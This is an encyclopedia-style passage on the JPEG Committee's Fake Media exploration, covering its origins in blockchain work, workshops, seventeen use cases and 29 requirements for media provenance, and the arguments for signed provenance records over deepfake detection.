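# JPEG Fake Media, the exploration that led to the JPEG Trust standard

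## Why the JPEG Committee took up fake media

JPEG Fake Media was a study of whether a technical standard could let people record, in a way that others could check, how a digital image was made and what happened to it afterwards. The JPEG Committee, the body behind the JPEG image format, began it in 2020. By then it had become hard to tell real recordings from deepfakes, which are images and videos in which deep-learning software swaps one face for another or invents a person. The study led to a public call for technology in April 2022, and the responses became the starting point for an international standard, JPEG Trust. The work centres on provenance, which is information about where an image, video or sound recording comes from and how people or programs have since changed it.

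### How the committee starts a standard

JPEG stands for Joint Photographic Experts Group. Its formal name is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 29/WG 1, which means it is working group 1 of subcommittee 29. The subcommittee deals with the coding of pictures, sound and other media, and belongs to a joint committee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. According to JPEG, the "Joint" in its own name refers to its collaboration with the International Telecommunication Union, not to this committee. The group usually meets four times a year. Its members are experts from industry and universities, and according to JPEG's *Why and How to Participate?* national standards bodies nominate them. A working group acts by consensus, whereas the subcommittee above it consists of national delegations and votes, according to an overview of its procedures by Sullivan (2026), the chair of SC 29.

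Before the formal procedure comes a study phase, which the committee calls an exploration. Temmermans, Bhowmik and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the JPEG Fake Media Initiative* (2021), give six steps on the way to a new standard:

1. Inform the people and organisations with a stake in the matter, and draw them in.
2. Collect use cases, the practical situations in which someone would need the standard. A journalist, for example, wants to check that a photograph of police violence comes from the time and place that the post gives.
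3. Assess the use cases and put them in order.
4. Derive requirements from them, technical demands that usually begin "the standard shall provide means to".
5. Settle how to test and compare competing technologies.
6. Issue a Call for Proposals, a public invitation to submit technology that meets the requirements.

An exploration can define the problem, decide which parts of it are close enough to the committee's competence, and decide whether to ask for technology, but it cannot make a standard. A standard requires a new work item, drafts and ballots, and by Sullivan's figures the first enquiry ballot alone takes 22 weeks, including preparation and translation. Even a successful call for technology doesn't guarantee a new standard, because the committee may put the chosen technology into extensions of existing ones. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 29's *SC29 Business Plan 2022* (2023) still lists provenance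 for fake media among the "potential new projects".

The JPEG Committee leaned towards a particular remedy for fake media from the start. In August 2020, JPEG's *Fake Media* (2020) already described a need for standard metadata (data that travel with a picture and describe it) and for ways to protect that metadata. The first roadmap, in the September 2020 slides *Fake Media* (Temmermans, Bhowmik and colleagues, 2020), ended with a decision on whether to issue a call. A year later, the call itself was the sixth step. The committee had largely settled on annotation before it collected use cases, so the use cases helped shape the standard but were less suited to showing whether annotation was the right answer.

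### Privacy tools, metadata boxes and blockchain

One reason the committee took up fake media early is that it already had most of the tools it needed. It had begun work on JPEG Privacy and Security with workshops in 2015 and issued a call for proposals in April 2017. The result became Part 4 of JPEG Systems, a suite of standards that add functions to the JPEG formats without changing how they compress images. *Exploration of Media Blockchain Technologies for JPEG Privacy and Security* (Temmermans, Bhowmik and colleagues, 2020) describes two sets of tools in Part 4. The protection tools encrypt part of an image or its metadata. For example, someone can cover a face with a smiley and store the real face, encrypted, in the same file. Ordinary software then shows the smiley, but a program with the right key can restore the face. The authenticity tools rely on hashes and digital signatures. A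 hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. A signature ties the hash to the holder of a secret key.

Both sets of tools use the JPEG Universal Metadata Box Format (JUMBF), which JPEG lists as Part 5 of the suite. A box is a labelled container that can hold text, a second image or any other data, with a description at the front identifying the kind of content. The original JPEG format has no boxes, but it allows application segments, which are chunks of up to 64 kilobytes that a decoder (the software that turns the file into a picture) skips if it cannot interpret them. An earlier standard, JPEG XT, had defined a way to wrap boxes in one or more segments of a type called APP11, and JUMBF uses the same method to store data in original-format JPEG files. Programs that predate JUMBF therefore still show an ordinary photograph, while newer programs can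 also read the record.

JUMBF can store a checksum, a hash used to detect changes, beside the content it covers, but anyone who alters the picture can compute a new checksum and overwrite the old one. Temmermans and colleagues therefore want a further check, though they find a drawback in every option. Invisible watermarks change the image. They consider a registration authority, which keeps the checksums elsewhere, a great alternative, but it requires everyone to rely on a third party.

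Blockchain seemed to offer a way to do without the third party. A blockchain is a register of linked blocks of data shared by many computers, so that no single owner controls it and nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. After its 78th meeting, in Rio de Janeiro, JPEG (2018) announced that it had created an ad hoc group on blockchain, a temporary group that works on a set task between meetings. By July of that year, JPEG's *Towards a Standardized Framework for Media Blockchain* (2018) listed "fake news" first among the problems that the technology might help with, ahead of copyright violation.

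The group held four workshops, in Vancouver (October 2018), Lisbon (January 2019), Geneva (March 2019) and Brussels (July 2019). Several talks already dealt with subjects close to fake media. In Vancouver, Victoria Lemieux spoke on blockchain records as evidence. In Geneva, Anthony Sahakian presented image forgery detection as a use for blockchain, and in Brussels, John Collomosse spoke on trusted archives of public documents. The resulting use cases included doctored crime-scene pictures and surveillance footage, along with advertising fraud, medical images and payment for photographers.

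Gerard (2018), in *The JPEG Committee is “exploring Blockchain”*, saw the project as an attempt to bring copy protection into JPEG files under a fashionable name rather than as a defence of truth. His reading has some support, since digital rights management comes first in the list of requirements that Temmermans and colleagues published in 2020. But the list also includes integrity, authenticity and the tracing of modifications, and those are the items that reappear in the fake media work. Committee members also acknowledged problems with blockchain itself. A register that nobody can erase is hard to reconcile with privacy law and the right to be forgotten, and the September 2020 slides put Bitcoin's electricity use at 73 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as Austria's.

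### The ad hoc group of July 2020

At its 88th meeting, held online in July 2020, the committee created a public ad hoc group on fake media. Frederik Temmermans of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel chaired it, with Deepayan Bhowmik of the University of Stirling as co-chair. The group was to produce an initial set of use cases and requirements, survey industry and government activity and list the relevant initiatives, engage stakeholders and attract contributions, and draw up an action plan. In the August statement, JPEG called the new work a "natural continuation" of the blockchain effort, at least where it concerned security and integrity. Two years later, Temmermans, Bhowmik and colleagues wrote in *A Media Security Framework Inspired by Emerging Challenges in Fake Media* that the blockchain initiative "ultimately led" to JPEG Fake Media.

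Sources give different starting dates for the exploration. Pinheiro (2020), in *JPEG Column*, reported that the committee had initiated it at the July 2020 meeting. *Towards an international standard to establish trust in media production* (2023), by Temmermans, Caldwell and colleagues, all committee members, gives October 2020. After its 89th meeting that month, the committee released its first public document on context, use cases and requirements, draft version 0.1, and invited experts to comment. This draft is probably why the later date came into use. In a workshop notice, JPEG (2023) describes a "four-year exploration" followed by the 2022 call, but only 21 months separate July 2020 from the call in April 2022. Four years before the call would be spring 2018, shortly after the blockchain group began, so the writer may have counted that group's work, though the notice gives no starting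 point.

### What the committee meant by "fake"

Deepfakes prompted the JPEG Committee to take up fake media. In the press release after its July meeting, the committee warned of social unrest, political rumours and hate crimes, and its convenor, Touradj Ebrahimi, promised "standards that can securely identify manipulated contents" (JPEG, 2020). The committee used "fake" for any manipulated media, however, whether the intention was good or bad, and noted that many producers want to declare what they have done to a picture, or may have to by law.

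The September slides list honest uses, namely film effects, the restoration of old films and colourisation, alongside forged passports and false insurance photographs. In the 2021 *Introduction*, Temmermans and colleagues mention the television series *For All Mankind*, which used deepfakes to bring Johnny Carson, John Lennon and Ronald Reagan into an alternative history. A label on such a scene protects viewers without harming the producers. Like a label on a doctored news photograph, it needs a description of the change that is securely tied to the file, which is a practical reason to treat honest and deceptive uses together.

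The committee took longer to settle its vocabulary. In August 2020 it called every change a manipulation, and even an honest film-maker was a "media manipulator". In its October press release, JPEG (2020) preferred "media modification" and kept "maliciously modified content" for the bad cases. The 2021 *Introduction* defined a modification as any change to a media asset, meaning a digital image, video, sound or text, and a manipulation as a modification "with the intention to induce misinterpretation". It defined fake media as any generated or modified media asset, whatever the intention, together with media used in a misleading way.

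The new definition was broader than the old one. It added images generated entirely by a program, which have no original to manipulate, and untouched photographs with false captions. This made the use of the word "fake" very odd, since on a literal reading a photograph with its contrast turned up is fake media. The committee later dropped the name for the standard. The line between modification and manipulation is also difficult to draw, because it depends on the intention of the person who made the change. A standard can describe the modification, but no file format can establish the intention behind it. The committee members partly concede this in a second paper of 2021, where they write that intent often depends on context, accompanying text and timing. Usage never became quite consistent. On the exploration's official page, JPEG still writes of annotating "media manipulations" in one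 sentence and "media modifications" a few lines later.

### Provenance instead of detection

The second paper, *JPEG Fake Media* (Temmermans, Bhowmik and colleagues, August 2021), contains the fullest argument for the committee's approach. All four authors held posts in the work they were defending, two of them as chair and co-chair of the ad hoc group. The alternative they had in mind was automatic detection, in which software examines an image and estimates whether someone has tampered with it or whether a machine made it.

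Detectors of fake media always lag behind the tools that generate it, because each improvement in forgery defeats the existing detectors until their developers adapt them.

Harmless processing sets off false alarms in deepfake detectors. Cameras and editing programs use neural networks to remove noise or sharpen detail, which leaves traces similar to those of a deepfake. Learned image compression, which the JPEG Committee was developing, may do the same. The Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition that Facebook and Microsoft organised with several universities, required entrants only to distinguish deepfakes from genuine recordings and did not cover harmless processing.

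Training a detector requires many reliably labelled examples of the forgeries it is meant to detect, but these are often unavailable because they are private, confidential or rare.

Detectors do not explain themselves. When one of them fails, its makers find it hard to tell why, or how to improve it.

False stories spread within hours or days, and platforms may be slow to install the newest detector, so detection tends to come after the harm is done.

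The paper concludes that a lasting solution has to come from outside the contest between fakes and detectors. If the camera, the photographer and the editing program each leave a secure record, a viewer can consult that record instead of guessing from the pixels. In their 2023 paper, Temmermans and colleagues add that false alarms lead to a "liar's dividend". Once people know that detectors misfire, anyone caught in a genuine recording can dismiss it as a deepfake.

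These steps are not equally strong. Research might ease the shortage of data and the lack of explanations for detectors' verdicts, and the paper suggests data augmentation and explainable methods. The claim that detectors always lag behind new manipulation methods is more fundamental, but the paper offers no error rates over time to support it. The complaint about slow platforms also applies to provenance, which depends on the same platforms, many of which strip metadata from uploaded pictures. The argument does establish that detection alone is not enough, but it leaves open how much provenance can do in its place.

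Nobody who sets out to deceive will attach an honest provenance record to a file, and most genuine pictures have no record either. Temmermans and colleagues propose that in the long run people should treat every asset without provenance as untrustworthy. The rule would be effective if nearly all genuine media carried records. Until then, people who followed it would also distrust family archives, photographs from older cameras, and the anonymous pictures of atrocities that human rights workers receive, which are among the exploration's use cases.

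A valid record can show that a certain camera took the picture and that nobody has altered it since, but the scene may still have been staged. Another of the committee's use cases is a set of pictures of the Grand Place in Brussels after the terrorist attacks, whose framing made the situation look more frightening than it may have been. Even a perfect signature would not have changed that impression. In the 2021 paper's example, a client who receives a finished picture from a photographer may not see the earlier edits and has to trust the photographer.

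*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, provides more recent evidence. Microsoft co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry group that writes the leading specification for signed provenance records, so its researchers have reason to favour provenance. Even so, they estimate that proprietary detectors may reach about 95 per cent accuracy when the generator is known and nobody is trying to fool the software. Off-the-shelf detectors do much worse, with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) below 70 per cent on hard test sets. Under deliberate attack, some detectors have caught fewer than 30 per cent of deepfakes. In Microsoft's experiments, training a detector on the attackers' images cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 41 to 2 per cent.

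A detector that is 95 per cent accurate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it is right 95 times in 100 on both real and synthetic pictures, and one picture in 100 is synthetic. Among 10,000 pictures, it will detect 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 real ones, so only about one alarm in six is correct. If half of all pictures are synthetic, 95 per cent of its alarms are correct. The false-alarm argument of 2021 was therefore strongest when synthetic images were rare. Young and colleagues expect synthetic images to outnumber authentic ones eventually, but they also expect most media to become a mixture of the two. Knowing that AI was involved would then help a viewer very little in deciding whether to believe a picture. They add that a better detector is in one respect more dangerous, because people will trust its remaining mistakes.

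A signature either matches the file or does not, so it has no accuracy rate of this kind. Signatures have other weaknesses. Young and colleagues find that an ordinary camera working offline cannot produce high-confidence provenance unless its hardware includes a secure enclave, a protected area for the signing keys. They describe attacks that make authentic pictures look synthetic and synthetic ones authentic. They also warn against discrediting honest media that lack a record, as the 2021 rule would do. They prefer to combine a signed record with an invisible watermark, so that a program can recover the record if someone removes it.

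The work of Young and colleagues supports the committee members on one point. A dishonest critic can feed a real photograph into a generator, obtain a near copy, and cast doubt on the original by showing that a detector classifies the copy as synthetic. A better detector would not help, because that classification is correct. The only protection Young and colleagues trust against such claims is a digital signature on the original file. They still regard detectors as the main defence in the opposite case, where a forger uses an open-source or custom-built generator and signs nothing.

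## Gathering use cases through workshops and public drafts

The committee asked outsiders to describe their situations because how much a provenance record can do depends on who consults it and what they need to know. In August 2020, JPEG said it wanted to hear from industry, the public bodies responsible for legislation, technology providers and end users. Committee members must be nominated, but anyone could join the ad hoc group's mailing list. In the September slides, JPEG asked newcomers only to spread the word and to send in use cases and requirements as short texts.

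### A new draft at every meeting

The JPEG Committee consulted mainly through a working document, "JPEG Fake Media: Context, Use Cases and Requirements". After version 0.1 in October 2020, it released a new public version at each of its next six meetings, the last alongside the call in April 2022. The January 2021 version, announced in *JPEG AI becomes a new work item of ISO/IEC* (JPEG Committee, 2021), came about a month after the first workshop. In April the JPEG Committee (2021) tidied the definitions and sorted the requirements into three categories. In October the JPEG Committee (2021) added a section on threat vectors, the routes by which an attacker might defeat the system, which filled a gap because use cases mostly describe what honest people want.

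The early consultation seems to have had some effect. The September 2020 slides, which predate version 0.1, list deepfakes, insurance fraud and green screens. The 2021 *Introduction* includes four cases that the slides don't mention: dashboard photographs for car insurers, pictures that support a repair bill, images in scientific papers and the data used to train AI. In it, Temmermans and colleagues thank nine experts for their input but don't attribute any case to a particular expert.

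After that the list stopped growing, at least for a while. The *Introduction* mentions only the first workshop, so it was probably written before the second. An August 2021 paper by the same authors draws on the July draft and has the same seventeen cases, one under a slightly different name. The changes the committee announced in between concerned definitions and requirements. Outsiders may have suggested cases that the committee turned down, but nobody can tell from the published record. The JPEG Committee's *Documentation on JPEG Fake Media* lists slides and recordings for all five workshops, but no comments on the drafts or replies to them.

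### The two workshops on fake media

The first workshop took place online on 15 December 2020 and lasted two hours. According to the JPEG Committee's *1st JPEG Fake Media Workshop Announcement* (2020), Ebrahimi and Temmermans opened it and three guests followed. Among them, Fred Truyen of KU Leuven spoke on authenticity, integrity and context, and Nasir Memon of New York University presented "a proactive approach to media authenticity". Such an approach prepares the evidence when someone makes the picture, whereas forensic experts look for traces afterwards.

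The third guest, Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe, introduced the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry consortium that wanted to give viewers facts about how a picture was made. According to Temmermans and colleagues, the initiative worked on the overall framework and JPEG on the signalling syntax, the rules for labelling and arranging the data in a file. The initiative had already adopted JPEG's box format, JUMBF, and used it even for PDF documents. The meeting was about needs, but the initiative already had a solution well under way when Rosenthol spoke. Adobe later answered the committee's call.

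The second workshop, on 25 March 2021, covered a wider range of subjects. The JPEG Committee's *2nd JPEG Fake Media Workshop Proceedings* (2021) list talks by Sabrina Caldwell of the Australian National University on how people perceive the credibility of images, Luisa Verdoliva of the University of Naples Federico II on deepfake detection, and Bruce MacCormack of the firm Neural Transform on synthetic media in newsrooms. Verdoliva's was the only talk in the series mainly about detection, an approach the committee had decided against.

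Several of these guests were not really outsiders. Truyen had written a 2018 article with Temmermans on the integrity of still images. MacCormack and Rosenthol had helped write the Content Authenticity Initiative's 2020 white paper. Caldwell and Rosenthol are among the nine experts whom the *Introduction* thanks. Such ties are common in standards work because experts on a subject tend to know each other, but they make the workshops weaker evidence of what people outside the project needed.

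### Joining forces with the NFT exploration

In April 2021 the committee began a second exploration, on non-fungible tokens (NFTs). An NFT is a unique entry on a blockchain that refers to an asset, often a digital picture. The market was booming, and a digital collage called *Everydays* had sold for 69 million dollars. The committee held two workshops on NFTs alone, in July and October 2021, and its next three covered both fake media and NFTs.

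Both explorations needed a reliable way to link data to a particular picture. A token has to point to a picture that is usually stored outside the blockchain, and a provenance record has to belong to one picture even though platforms often strip such records from the file. An ordinary cryptographic hash no longer matches once a platform recompresses the picture. A perceptual hash summarises what the picture looks like, so it survives recompression, but it may also match a picture with a small, important alteration. Both explorations also needed to identify actors, meaning the people, devices and programs that make, change or sell a picture.

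The joint workshops dealt largely with these matters:

- On 11 January 2022, Temmermans set out the common challenges, and Daniel Maricic of Kelp.Digital gave the only guest talk. The JPEG Committee's *3rd JPEG NFT and Fake Media Workshop Proceedings* (2022) give its title as "Introducing Copyright 3.0, no need for NFTs", an odd choice for a workshop partly about NFTs.
- On 12 April 2022, Neal Krawetz of Hacker Factor Solutions compared perceptual and cryptographic hashes. John Collomosse of the University of Surrey, who had already spoken at the blockchain workshop in Brussels, presented fingerprints that help trace an image to its source, as the JPEG Committee's *4th JPEG NFT and Fake Media Workshop Proceedings* (2022) record.
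- On 30 June 2022, Titusz Pan of Craft presented ISCC, a code that software computes from the content itself, so that no central office has to issue it. In the JPEG Committee's *5th JPEG NFT and Fake Media Workshop Proceedings* (2022), the other two speakers are Catherine Fankhauser of SICPA, on electronic identity, and Sylvie Lacroix of SEALED, on European identity regulation. Both dealt with self-sovereign identity, in which people hold their own digital credentials instead of relying on one central provider.

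In April 2022 the committee merged the two ad hoc groups. According to the JPEG Committee's *JPEG issues a call for proposals for JPEG Fake Media* (2022), their use cases differed, but the requirements and relevant solutions overlapped considerably.

There is a good case for the merger, because two separate groups might have produced incompatible ways of attaching data to the same JPEG file. In their 2023 paper, Temmermans and colleagues add that a buyer needs to know whether an asset is authentic before taking ownership, and that a blockchain can sometimes help establish this.

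But tokens and provenance records serve different purposes. A token can show who holds it but not who took the picture, and anyone can issue one for a stolen or invented picture. Temmermans and colleagues themselves quote the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet, who holds that for intellectual property "NFTs do not change anything". The two uses can also have conflicting identity requirements. A seller of digital art wants a lasting public link to the work, while a witness who films a crime by the police may need to stay anonymous. In 2018, Gerard suspected that the blockchain work was really about copy protection. The NFT use cases selected in the JPEG Committee's *IEC, ISO and ITU issue a call for proposals for joint standardization* (2022), such as collectible JPEGs and micro-licensing, were unlikely to reassure anyone who shared that suspicion.

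The merger was sensible for designing tools but rather bad for collecting use cases. None of the six guest talks at the joint workshops mentioned a newsroom, a court or an insurer in its title. The workshops also came late, with the fourth held less than two weeks before the meeting that issued the final call and the fifth two months after that meeting. The JPEG Committee did keep the formal results separate, and its *Documentation on JPEG NFT* lists a distinct call for NFT technology, dated July 2023.

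### Seventeen use cases in four groups

Temmermans and colleagues sort the cases of 2021 into four groups. The right-hand column gives the question behind each case, in simplified form.

| Group | Use case | Who wants to know what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation and disinformation | Media usage in breaking news | A journalist: is this protest picture genuine, and from the stated place and time? |
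| | Deepfake detection | A news host: is this video of the president real? |
| | Content authenticity checking | An investigative journalist or human rights worker: does this picture of atrocities come from the stated era and place? |
| | Content usage tracing | A photographer: where do my pictures appear, and in what context? |
| | Fraud in academic research | A journal reviewer: has anyone altered the image behind this result? |
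| | Photographic framing | A journalist: what did the scene look like from other angles? |
| Forgery and media forensics | Insurance fraud | An insurer: has anyone altered this accident picture? |
| | Mileage reporting photo | A car insurer: has anyone altered this dashboard picture? |
| | Photo for cost charge | The parties to a repair bill: are the before and after pictures intact and correctly dated? |
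| | Evidence of trial | A prosecutor: does this surveillance film come from the claimed place and time? |
| | Media sharing on social media | A reader: who made, changed and published this picture, and is the profile photo synthetic? |
| | Credibility of AI training image data sets | An online auction service: did a camera take every picture in this set? |
| Media creation | Movie special effects | Film viewers: which shots come from a computer? |
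| | Media transcoding | A photographer: do authorship and rights data survive each conversion? |
| | Chroma keying or silhouette extraction | Viewers: was the reporter really there? |
| Media modification | Image colourisation and restoration | Viewers: are these the original colours? |
| | Photo editing | Magazine readers: how severe was the retouching? |

In most of the twelve cases in the first two groups, someone has to judge a file that came from another person, and depends on that person having left a record. In the other five, the maker wants to declare something and can attach the record. Temmermans and colleagues warn that the groups don't divide neatly into bad and good intent, and describe the list as open. Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, the case of a reader checking a news article on social media is listed under forgery, although it seems to belong with misinformation.

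### A protest, a dashboard and a green screen

Three of the cases show how much the value of a record varies with the circumstances.

The journalist has found the picture of police violence in a social media post and must decide fast whether it is genuine and comes from the stated place and time. The journalist could settle much of this if the camera had signed the picture together with its time and location and that record had survived, but both are doubtful. Temmermans and colleagues note that platforms strip metadata partly because it can reveal private information such as a location. A person who photographs the police also has an obvious reason to leave the location out. Even if the record survives, a signature only protects the time and place against later changes, so it doesn't help if the camera's clock was wrong. Usually the journalist finds no record and still has to telephone witnesses.

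The car insurer is in a much better position. It gives a discount to customers who drive little, and once a year it asks them for a photograph of the front panel showing the mileage and the time. It needs to know whether anyone has altered the picture. Because it offers the discount, it can require customers to use an app that signs each photograph and sends it directly to the insurer, not through a social network. The record could then show that the pixels have not changed since capture. It could also show when the photograph was taken, which is a useful check because the driver can set the dashboard clock. It could not show that the odometer is accurate or that the car is the customer's, and a photograph of a screen displaying a doctored dashboard would still carry a valid signature. The record would still prevent the easiest fraud, which is editing the digits in the photograph.

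In chroma keying, the technique behind the green screen, a reporter stands in front of a plain coloured background and software replaces that colour with another scene. Viewers need to know whether the reporter was really at the location. The broadcaster knows, and its editing software could automatically note in the provenance record that two sources were combined. This would fully inform viewers, provided that their television or phone displays the label. But a dishonest broadcaster could leave the record out, or film the reporter in front of a large video screen. With the video screen, the camera would record a single unedited shot, so the provenance record would be correct but misleading.

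### Misleading pictures that nobody edited

Photographic framing is the most awkward of the seventeen use cases for the project, because the journalist's frightening pictures of the Grand Place are genuine. The case was called "manipulated framing" in the September 2020 slides. The new name fits the committee's vocabulary better, since nobody had modified the pictures.

The remedy in the *Introduction* is to compare them with pictures of the same place and time from other perspectives. Provenance could help, since reliable times and locations would make the other pictures easier to find and trust. But the journalist would then need a searchable collection of many people's records with the locations left in, which conflicts with the privacy concerns that led platforms to remove them. The case was worth including because it shows a limit of annotation that the deepfake cases don't.

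Content usage tracing also requires more than a record in a file. The metadata inside a picture cannot show a photographer where copies have appeared, so somebody has to search the web for them. Fingerprints such as those Collomosse presented are suited to that search, so here the joint workshops did serve one of the original use cases.

### Whose needs the cases represent

Journalists and photographers are well represented in the seventeen use cases. People who work in the news raise the question in four of the first six. Photographers have three cases in total, insurers have two, and ordinary social media readers have one, although film viewers and magazine readers would benefit from the labels in several others. Temmermans and colleagues later included amateur scientists and genealogists among the people who need secure annotation, but neither group has its own use case.

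The use cases leave out the people in the pictures. None is about someone who finds their own face in a deepfake, though the *Introduction* mentions defamation as a danger and includes celebrity impersonation among its topics. The prosecutor with the surveillance film has a use case, but there is none for the defendant, who may have just as much reason to check it. Nor is there a separate use case for the anonymous source who sends pictures to the human rights worker, though the source's safety may depend on what the record reveals.

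The guest speakers were a narrower group than the users in the table. Of the twelve guests at the five workshops, five came from universities and seven from companies, most of which worked in technology or identity. None represented a court, an insurer, a human rights organisation or a social media platform, though the protest case depends on what such platforms do with metadata. MacCormack's talk came closest to a user's point of view.

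The audience may have been more varied than the speakers. Photoconsortium, an association for photographic heritage, passed on the invitation to the second workshop, so the news reached people other than engineers. But the workshop pages give no attendance figures, and the seventeen descriptions do not indicate whether an insurer asked for the mileage case or a committee member imagined it. They also do not estimate how often each situation arises or how much harm it does.

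## Turning use cases into technical requirements

The JPEG Committee drew up its technical requirements alongside the use cases between August 2020 and April 2022, and the list of requirements grew considerably.

### From seven capabilities to 29 requirements

In August 2020, before any workshop had taken place, JPEG listed seven "key capabilities" of a possible standard:

- a secure signal that someone had modified the content
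- a description of the type of modification
- an indication of how likely a modification was, and where in the picture
- a protected record of details such as purpose and copyright
- identification of the source
- a check of the content's integrity
- a history of the changes

The *Introduction*, which reflects the work as of early 2021, lists 14 requirements. Nine concern describing modifications, and five concern linking the descriptions securely to the picture. Temmermans and colleagues had added ways to compress the descriptions, keep them outside the file and restrict access to them.

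Temmermans and colleagues' August 2021 paper, based on the July draft (document N92018), lists 29 requirements in three groups of nine, twelve and eight. The new requirements include support for formats other than JPEG, a measure of how much a picture has changed, the registration of assets and actors, and a way to mark information as anonymous. The total is slightly inflated because the integrity check appears in two groups and the registration of assets appears twice in one group.

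Some additions fit particular use cases. The magazine photographer wanted labels to show how severe the retouching was, which requires measuring the change. The green-screen reporter needs a record that refers to both source pictures. These links are plausible, but the papers don't show which use cases led to which requirements. The case of the frightening pictures of the Grand Place got no requirement of its own. All seven capabilities from August 2020 survive in some form among the 29, so the use cases mostly added detail to an existing plan.

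The final version is N100156, "Use Cases and Requirements for JPEG Fake Media", which the JPEG Committee dates to its April 2022 meeting. In their 2023 paper, Temmermans and colleagues summarise its three groups of requirements: media creation and modification descriptions; metadata embedding and referencing; and authenticity, integrity and trust model. They say the list is broad because the range of users is wide, and report that the committee thought existing technology could meet the requirements. They don't give the individual requirements. The August 2021 paper remains the fullest guide to those, though some wording may have changed before the final version.

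The 29 requirements are not ranked by importance. Nearly all begin with "shall", the standards term for an obligation, so compressing a description has the same status as verifying a picture. The call for technology set no priorities either, since JPEG (2022) welcomed any contribution that addressed at least one requirement.

### Describing how a picture was made and changed

A description must state who made or changed an asset, and how, where and when they did it. It gives the type of change, such as a contrast adjustment, and a broader category, such as restoration or composition. It can also mark the altered region. If an editor retouches only a face, the description can outline the face so that a viewer knows the editor declared no other change.

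The purpose of a change is harder to record because only the editor knows it and a dishonest editor can enter anything. The draft second edition of JPEG Trust by ISO (2025) makes the purpose an optional free-text field.

The standard also has to let people state the probability that a picture was modified, whether a person or an algorithm made the estimate, and by what method. The list of 14 included the probability but not the method. Adding the method was sensible because an estimate of 80 per cent from a tested detector is different evidence from an editor's guess of 80 per cent. The requirement also gave detectors a role in a project that had moved away from them, since a newsroom could attach a detector's result to a picture that arrived with no recorded history.

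The measure of change is a poor guide to how much an edit matters. The committee asked for an "objective similarity metric" that compares a picture with a reference version, and ISO includes two in its draft. One is the root mean square error, which is calculated by squaring the difference in brightness at each pixel, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Suppose an editor removes a gun that covers 0.1 per cent of a photograph, changing those pixels by 100 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The mean square is 0.001 × 100² = 10, so the error is about 3.2. If the editor instead brightens the whole picture by 10 levels, the error is 10, about three times as large, even though the change is harmless. The photo-editing use case required labels that separate tone adjustments from added or removed content, and the type of change is far more useful for this than the score.

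### Attaching the record to the picture

The second group of requirements covers where the record is stored and how it stays connected to the picture. The record has to fit the JPEG Systems framework, which includes JUMBF boxes, and older programs should still be able to open the file.

The standard has to support several hashes, signatures and fingerprints for one asset, each with its own scope. A single signature over a whole file would become invalid as soon as a news agency corrected the caption. If the photographer signs the pixels and the caption separately, the agency can replace the caption and sign the new one, and the photographer's signature on the pixels stays valid.

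Users must also be able to compare the current picture or its metadata with an earlier version, or restore that version. This requires storing the old data, which takes space and, if anyone can open it, may expose what an edit was meant to hide, such as a bystander's face that the photographer blurred. The committee also requires conditional access to metadata, which would let the photographer restrict who can see the old version.

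The file also has to specify whether editing software should keep, delete or update each box after a change, or warn the user. After cropping, for example, the software should keep a copyright notice but delete a stored preview that still shows the removed area, though these instructions have no effect if the software ignores them.

### What counts as authentic

The third group requires that users be able to verify an asset's authenticity and its integrity, meaning that nothing has corrupted it. Users must also be able to register assets and actors, which means storing information about them separately from the file.

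The committee defines an authentic asset as one that is "verifiable and/or trustworthy". The "or" makes this definition broad, because an unsigned photograph from an honest source qualifies even though nobody can check it. The *Introduction* defined "trustworthy" as "able to be relied on as truthful", which no signature can guarantee. The 2025 draft uses a weaker definition, "able to be relied on as being what it is asserted to be".

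The rule on anonymity has a similar problem. The standard must allow a record to mark information as anonymous, obscured or redacted, and users should treat missing information as anonymised. This protects people who leave a field blank. But it also means users should treat a blank location the same way whether the photographer hid it, the camera had no GPS receiver or someone deleted it later.

### A photographer's picture from camera to social media

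Temmermans and colleagues illustrate provenance with the example of a professional photographer who sends a picture to a client, who posts it online. The camera is the origin, and its RAW file, the largely unprocessed data from the sensor, is the source. The photographer straightens and crops the picture, raises the contrast and corrects the white balance, then exports a high-quality JPEG called the digital master. The table shows how the requirements apply to each stage.

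| Stage | What the record can hold | What may be lost | Whom the viewer has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera and RAW source | Device, time, place, a hash and a signature | The place, if the photographer switches it off | The camera's maker, and whoever set the clock |
| Editing | Type, region and purpose of each change, with a reference to the RAW file | Steps in software that keeps no record, and the cropped edges | The photographer and the maker of the software |
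| Digital master | The photographer's signature and, if wanted, the full history | Any history the photographer leaves out | The photographer |
| Client's copy | The same signature, which still matches the file | Access to everything before the master | The photographer, for all earlier steps |
| Social media version | A new entry for the smaller size and stronger compression | Often the entire record | The platform if it signs an entry, otherwise the account that posted the picture |

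Not every use needs a complete provenance chain, and ISO illustrates this with a wedding photographer. A client who chose the photographer can probably accept a record with a gap before the master image. The same record is less useful to a stranger on social media, who has no relationship with the photographer.

The last step causes the most trouble even when the platform keeps the metadata. Rescaling breaks the match with the photographer's hash, so the platform would have to check the old record, add an entry for its own change and sign the result. In ISO's draft, a viewer may then need to validate only the last signature, provided each signer checked the one before. But a careless platform can put a valid signature on a picture whose earlier record was false. ISO lists a related danger, that a signer may receive a retouched picture and sign it without authenticating the original.

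### Why platforms remove metadata

Temmermans and colleagues write that platforms strip metadata for privacy and because large records use bandwidth and storage. They therefore wanted ways to protect private details and to keep large records outside the file.

An embedded record travels with the picture, and a viewer can read it without contacting anyone. An external record keeps the file small, and one reason ISO's draft gives for choosing it is that the record may be larger than the picture itself. But an external record needs a link, and if that link is a web address in the metadata, a platform that strips metadata will remove it too.

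An invisible watermark or a fingerprint has to link the picture to its record in an outside store. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a study for the World Privacy Forum, found that repeated compression can spoil a fingerprint match, that few outside stores exist, and that it is unclear who should run them and pay for the computing. The stores may also close, and ISO leaves it to the holder of the content to keep linked records available.

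Recovering a stripped record can also expose information that was removed for good reason. If a platform deletes the location of someone's home but a watermark leads any viewer to a complete copy elsewhere, viewers can still find the location. That copy needs access controls too, and the photographer needs to know that it exists.

### Identifying people and protecting them

The requirements call for both the registration of actors and anonymity. A photographer who wants payment needs a name on the picture, but a name could endanger the human rights worker's anonymous source.

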